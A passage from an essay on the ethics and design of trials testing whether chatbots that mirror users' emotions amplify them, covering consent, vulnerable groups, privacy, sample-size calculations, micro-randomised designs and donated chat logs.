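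It isn't clear who was responsible. The moderators said the university had formally warned the principal investigator. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The university had at first called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers eventually apologised and chose not to publish.

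Michelle Meyer's argument doesn't justify this experiment, because Reddit had no acceptable policy of filling the forum with comments from fictitious survivors. The experiment could also harm people who never received an AI comment. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. A chatbot study can avoid that problem by telling participants that they are talking to software.

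### Protecting people in a trial

Kirk and colleagues show that researchers can study a chatbot's emotional effects openly. An ethics committee approved their month-long trial, participants gave informed consent, and their welfare was monitored continuously. The trial included only adults and kept their daily chats short.

A trial of amplification may need replies that researchers expect to worsen some people's mood. Michelle Meyer and colleagues note that many ethicists would reject a trial that gives people a treatment already known to be inferior. Mirroring isn't known to be inferior, and it accompanied less anger in Li and Shih's experiment. Researchers could therefore honestly tell a review board that mirroring might help or hurt, which they couldn't say of a chatbot that encouraged revenge. The possible harm also depends on the user. Leaving the employee slightly angrier for an hour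 is a minor harm, but the same replies could be dangerous if the employee were threatening to attack the colleague.

Researchers can exclude people in crisis and stop the experimental replies if a crisis develops during the trial. But amplification may harm the excluded people most, and a reassuring result wouldn't apply to them. Tests with scripted users can at least show how a model replies to someone in crisis.

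Leaving out minors creates a similar gap. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship. US research rules generally require both a parent's permission and the child's agreement. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents may be unwilling to ask for permission, so a trial could miss the teenagers who rely on chatbots most.

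Ending a trial can hurt people who have grown attached to the chatbot. In Kirk's trial, sadness when conversations ended rose mainly in the last week. Researchers could tell participants the end date at the start, gradually reduce the number of chats and check on participants afterwards. Letting everyone keep the chatbot would spare them the loss, but then no one would monitor the most attached people as they continued using it.

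Asking for consent can reveal a study's hypothesis. People who read that a study is testing whether sympathetic chatbots make them angrier may answer with that in mind. According to Swissinfo, misinformation researchers sometimes give only a broad topic at first and explain the exact purpose afterwards. Participants still know that they are in a study and agree to the use of their data. A consent form for a chatbot trial could likewise leave out mirroring but say that versions differ in tone, that some might leave people feeling worse, and that anyone may stop. Afterwards, the researchers could explain the full purpose and offer to delete participants' data.

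Chat logs are more sensitive than most of the text researchers collect. Kirk's participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and slightly higher with relationship-seeking models. The logs also describe people who never consented, such as the colleague who took the analysis. Norms for studying public posts are already loose. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned ethics review or something similar. Researchers can avoid reading private messages by scoring them automatically, as Facebook did. But if a participant writes about suicide, someone may have to read the conversation to help, and the consent form should warn participants of this.

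### The cost of not experimenting

Avoiding these experiments doesn't protect people from the assistants they already use. A third of Kirk's participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. If nobody tests how those products affect feelings, developers will choose the products' tone based on intuition or user approval.

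Intuition can be wrong. Michelle Meyer and colleagues describe how Pearson Education drew criticism for randomly giving schools different versions of its software, some with encouraging messages and one without. Students who got no messages attempted more problems. Without the experiment, Pearson might well have added the messages for everyone.

Puschmann and Bozdag worry that public anger will lead companies to stop publishing their research, which would make its ethics harder to scrutinise. This is a good reason to make open experiments easier, but it doesn't justify secret ones. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study unethical but argue for transparent experiments.

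Getting consent is hardest in studies of very small effects, because these studies need so many people. A study needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.02, the largest in Facebook's experiment. Few universities could recruit that many, but a company with 500 million weekly users would have 100,000 volunteers if one user in 5,000 agreed. Those volunteers might differ from other users, but random assignment would still allow a fair comparison between the groups.

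## A study design that could answer the question

To measure amplification, a trial has to vary the emotion in an assistant's replies and ask people how they feel before and after each session. Li and Shih's anger experiment came closest, but all of its participants were angry and all of its replies offered another view of the event. The trial below would include pleasant and unpleasant feelings, keep the advice the same and vary only the tone.

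### The number to estimate

The aim is to find out how much more strongly the feeling after a session depends on the feeling before it when the assistant mirrors than when it stays even-toned. With feelings scored as distances from each person's usual state, the equation suggested for Kirk and colleagues' trial becomes:

feeling after = *a* + *c* × feeling before + *d* × mirroring + *e* × mirroring × feeling before

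"Mirroring" is 1 if the assistant mirrored and 0 if it stayed even-toned. The share of the starting feeling that remains is *c* after an even-toned session and *c* + *e* after a mirroring one, so a positive *e* means amplification and a negative *e* means damping. The term *d* is the effect of mirroring on someone who starts in their usual state.

In this invented example, *a* is 5, *c* is 0.5, *d* is 0 and *e* is 0.1.

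| Feeling before | After even-toned replies | After mirroring replies |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | −15 | −19 |
| −20 | −5 | −7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| +20 | 15 | 17 |
| +40 | 25 | 29 |
| Average: 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both groups end at +5 on average, but mirroring preserves 60% of the starting feeling instead of 50%, which leaves the unhappiest person 4 points lower and the happiest 4 points higher.

Estimating a single value of *e* means assuming that mirroring affects pleasant and unpleasant feelings equally. Researchers should estimate *e* separately for people who start above and below their usual state, because an assistant might amplify excitement but not anger.

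*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) fitted an equation of this kind to the moods of 1,565 junior doctors. Each week for six months, an app randomly sent each doctor either notifications about mood, exercise or sleep, or none. The product term was −0.052 (95% confidence interval −0.081 to −0.023). Notifications raised the next week's mood by 0.19 points after a week with an average mood of 3, and lowered it by 0.12 after a week with an average of 9. They therefore made both low and high moods slightly less extreme.

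The nearest published result for chatbots is Heffner and colleagues' comparison of chatting with journalling. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing a journal entry, and the advantage was 6.8 points larger (on a 100-point scale) for negative topics than for positive ones. This looks like damping, because happiness depended less on the topic after a chat. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the chatbot users were almost eight years older on average. Chats also lasted about five minutes and journal entries only about one, so feelings had longer to fade in the chatbot group.

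### Three tones, one set of advice

The trial needs three versions of the assistant: mirroring, even-toned and soothing. To keep their advice the same, a model could draft each reply and then rewrite it in the assigned tone, keeping every fact, suggestion and judgement. The even-toned replies should be rewritten too, so that rewriting isn't itself a difference between the versions.

Varying only the tone of the replies is difficult. The soothing reply to the employee whose colleague stole the analysis might include "You don't have to settle it tonight", which is advice to wait. The mirroring reply might include "Anyone would be livid", which is a judgement that the anger is reasonable. If only one arm contains such a sentence, the trial can't separate the effect of that sentence from the effect of tone.

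Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why randomisation doesn't remove this problem. Researchers can randomise a chatbot's policy, the rule by which it produces replies, and measure the effect. But a policy that makes replies more civil may also make the chatbot seem more expert or lead to longer conversations. A difference between the arms reflects the effect of the whole policy, and attributing it to tone requires evidence that little else changed.

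Before the trial, researchers could give all three versions the same few hundred user messages. A judge who doesn't know which version wrote a reply would list its facts, advice and claims about other people's motives, and score its emotion. Only the emotion scores should differ between the versions, and the replies should be about equally long. The researchers should repeat the check on conversations from the trial, because users will answer the three versions differently and their advice may then start to differ.

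Shin and colleagues had two human coders check the scores for some of their scripted conversations about rash plans. The coders ranked the replies much as the main judge did (a correlation of 0.70) but scored them about 24 points higher, so every arm of the study needs the same judge. An audit also found that technical faults had cut some replies short or left them empty. Two of the most expensive models had seemed unaffected by users' distress until the researchers collected those replies again.

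A fourth group, for comparison, would write in a journal without an assistant for as long as the others chat. Researchers should tell this group at the start that they will be journalling, because someone who opens an app hoping to talk and finds a blank page may be disappointed. Shi and colleagues found that people rate support differently depending on whether it is the kind they asked for.

### Randomising people, sessions or replies

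If the model keeps one tone with each person for a month, the trial can detect effects that build up, such as a growing need for reassurance. But people differ greatly, so this design needs many participants. The arms may also stop being comparable over time. For example, if mirroring encourages people to come back when they are furious, later sessions in that arm will start with more anger.

Randomly assigning the tone at the start of each session avoids that problem, because the assignment happens after the person has decided to chat. It also lets researchers compare the same person's sessions under different tones. But one session's effect may carry over into the next, and users may find it strange when an assistant is indignant one day and calm the next.

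A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person repeatedly. Murphy (2015) proposed the design for health apps in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, where each user might be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. The protocol *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions* plans to randomise each of 35 patients with chronic pain 143 times over 12 weeks. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that each day chose one of five ways to write a motivational message, some using a language model, and asked for a mood rating.

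*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to sessions that people start themselves. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised with simulated patients whenever they liked, and after each session the system randomly chose one of four review activities. The students preferred AI feedback combined with detailed reflection on their own replies, rating it 1.29 points above the simplest activity on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29).

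The study was so small that it could detect this only because the effect was large. Students also rated only 91 of the 171 sessions. After the best-liked activity, students asked fewer strong questions in the next session, although asking them was one of the skills the course taught. A trial of emotional tone should therefore not treat how much people like the assistant as a measure of how they feel.

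Randomising the tone of a single reply can separate two quantities in the simple loop. *r* is the share of a feeling that survives without outside influence, and *b* is how strongly a reply's emotion acts on the user. A share *r* of the feeling remains after an even-toned reply, and *r* + *b* remains after a reply that mirrors the feeling exactly. If 80% remains after even-toned replies and 100% after mirroring ones, *r* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2.

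People would have to interrupt the conversation to rate their feelings. Asking them once per session, after a randomly chosen reply, would be less disruptive than asking after every reply.

A trial can combine these designs. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* reports a 30-day study that put 60% of users in a micro-randomised trial and kept the rest on one of two fixed notification policies. A trial of tone could randomly assign a tone at each session for 60% of chatbot users and keep the other 40% on one tone throughout. The larger group would provide the main estimate of *e*, and the smaller group would show whether effects build up over the month.

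### When to ask

Four weeks of chatting, with a week of ratings beforehand and a follow-up a month later, would cover both short and lasting effects.

| Time | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Week before the trial | Ratings at random times, to find each person's usual state |
| Before each session | Anger, valence and arousal |
| Immediately after each session | The same ratings |
| One hour after each session | The same ratings |
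| Three random times a day | The same ratings |
| Start, end and one month later | Questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being |

The rating an hour later matters because a reply that feels good at the time might keep someone brooding all evening. The random prompts also record feelings on days when participants don't open the app.

Several studies have used parts of this schedule. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned employees of a technology company to one of four AI agents, including GPT-4 with and without an instruction to be empathetic. For about four weeks, participants started a chat when they wanted help and rated their mood before and after it. The 109 people who finished had 695 conversations, and the researchers offer 672 of them, anonymised, to others.

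Anyone with access to the mood ratings could estimate a product term, though about 27 people per agent is too few for a precise answer. Participants also had to score every AI reply for empathy before they rated their mood again, so the second rating may partly reflect how tedious the scoring was. A trial of amplification should ask participants about their feelings before asking them to score the replies.

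*MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a four-week study in which 60 people discussed a stressful event with a chatbot every two days and rated their feelings before and after each chat. The researchers did not assign the study's two chatbots at random, so a new study could use the same schedule but would need to randomise the assignment.

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows why a study should include a follow-up. Its 102 participants talked with role-playing companions for a week, answered mood prompts during the chats, and then spent a week without the companions. Participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt some relief while chatting, but in some of these groups depression worsened during the second week. Because everyone had used a companion, the study can't show whether depression worsened because of using it, losing it, or something else.

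### Using ratings and text together

Participants' own ratings should be the main outcome, but a model should also score their messages. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a 30-day pilot trial, found that the positivity of users' text rose more with a chatbot that taught skills from a form of psychotherapy than with a general chatbot. Questionnaires on mindfulness and emotion regulation showed similar changes in both groups. The text scores may have captured a short-lived improvement that the questionnaires missed, or users may have been practising the positive phrases that the exercises encouraged.

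Users write the first message of a session before seeing any reply, so they can't have copied the assistant's words. Researchers can therefore score the text of that message as a second measure of the starting feeling. Random errors in the starting rating make *e* look too small. The rating and the text score probably have mostly separate errors, so researchers can use the agreement between them to estimate how noisy the rating is and correct *e*.

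### People who leave, and people who come only when upset

The researchers should send the follow-up questions by phone even to users who closed the chat early, and include everyone in the analysis, grouped by the tone they were randomly assigned.

Shi and colleagues prevented early exits by fixing chat length at five minutes, but they excluded people if either side sent fewer than three messages. That rule was reasonable for their purpose, though in a trial of tone it could exclude the people whom a reply annoyed most.

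NeCamp and colleagues filled in missing ratings by multiple imputation, which predicts them many times from the data people did provide and combines the results. They then found that their conclusion about step counts depended on the method, but their conclusion about mood did not. Imputation can still mislead if people stop answering because of how a reply made them feel, so researchers should also report how *e* would change if everyone who stopped answering were, say, 10 points angrier than predicted.

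If people chat only when they are upset, random assignment still keeps the comparison between tones fair, but the trial can't show whether mirroring amplifies happiness.

The random prompts offer a partial solution. When someone reports a strong feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, the app could randomly invite them to chat half of the time. Comparing everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't would also show how the offer of a chat affects people who are already angry. The comparison has to include people who declined, since they may differ from those who accepted.

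### How many people

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare the averages of two equal groups, they then need

people per group = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is now the effect size, the difference in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.1 needs about 1,570 people per group, compared with about 39,200 for Facebook's 0.02.

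Collecting several ratings from each person reduces the sample sizes needed. With *m* ratings per person that correlate at ρ, the required sample size is multiplied by (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*. Twenty ratings that correlate at 0.4 give a factor of 0.43, which cuts 1,570 people per group to about 675. Further ratings help very little because ratings from one person partly repeat each other. Even an unlimited number would require about 630 people per group.

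The product term has its own formula:

people per group = 15.7 × (unexplained variance / variance of starting ratings) / *e*²

The unexplained variance is the variation in final ratings that starting ratings don't predict. If it is three-quarters of the variance of the starting ratings, detecting an *e* of 0.1 takes about 1,180 people per group with one session each. If noise in the starting rating halves the measured *e* to 0.05, that number quadruples to about 4,700. It would quadruple again if most people started close to their usual state and the starting ratings had half the standard deviation. This is why detecting amplification usually takes more people than detecting a change in average mood.

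Twenty sessions per person would help a great deal. About 490 people per group would then be enough to detect a measured *e* of 0.05, if the unexplained variation is unrelated from one session to the next and the share of feeling that remains varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. This also assumes that each person keeps one tone. People who switch between tones provide more information each.

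The researchers must also recruit extra people to allow for dropout. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for their month-long ChatGPT trial, and 981 completed it. At that rate, a trial that needs 490 people per group would have to recruit about 1,270 per group. Kirk and colleagues kept about 89% of their participants, and at that rate the trial would have to recruit only about 550 per group. They also found no difference in dropout between groups, which matters more for a fair comparison than the overall rate.

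*MRT-SS Calculator* (2016) describes a tool that does such calculations for micro-randomised trials and allows for times when people aren't available. The tool is designed for average effects, so researchers would probably need to simulate the trial to plan for the product term.

### What a company could do

AI companies could run most of this trial without building anything new. When a company gives a new model to a random share of volunteers first, it could ask some of them, and some users of the old model, to rate their feelings before and after one session. Giving volunteers the same model with two sets of instructions about tone would be more informative, because a new model usually differs from the old one in more than tone.

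Companies could also learn from conversations they have already logged, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a logged reply scored 0.3 for anger, and the company ran the same model on the same preceding text 20 more times. If those replies averaged 0.1, the extra 0.2 came from chance, not from the user's mood. Comparing what users wrote after unusually angry replies with what they wrote after unusually calm ones would then come close to a micro-randomised trial.

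Fresh and Shin warn that studies of single messages often fail because the recorded history leaves out something about the person that affects both the next message and the outcome. A chatbot's operator can avoid this problem if it has kept everything the model received and the exact version of the model. But the outcome would still be measured from users' text unless the operator had also asked them how they felt. Angrier replies might also differ in content as well as tone.

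### What outsiders could do with donated logs

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that Article 15(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the data a platform holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 300 people who used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, uploaded them to the researchers' website and answered a survey. The files record when each message was written and which model replied.

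Other projects have collected conversations in different ways. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria used ChatGPT's export feature to donate 202,590 conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) relied on a company that pays volunteers to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories.

A user's full chat history shows how they write on an ordinary day, which Anthropic's sample of single conversations could not. Researchers could use it to estimate how far a user's tone would return to normal without the assistant's help. They could also ask people to report their mood when prompted at random times for a month, then donate that month's chats. This would link reported moods to conversations that weren't arranged for the study.

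Such a study would still be observational. Outside researchers can't see the hidden instructions a model received, so they could regenerate each reply only under roughly the same conditions. People also choose whether to donate their chats, and someone who spent a month asking a chatbot about their divorce may delete those chats before donating or never volunteer.

Removing names doesn't make the logs anonymous in practice. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) shows that AI can infer personal characteristics from conversations even after researchers remove identifying details. To protect privacy, a program on the donor's computer could score the messages for emotion and upload only the scores, times and mood ratings. The researchers could then check the program's scores against the text only if some donors agreed to share their full conversations.
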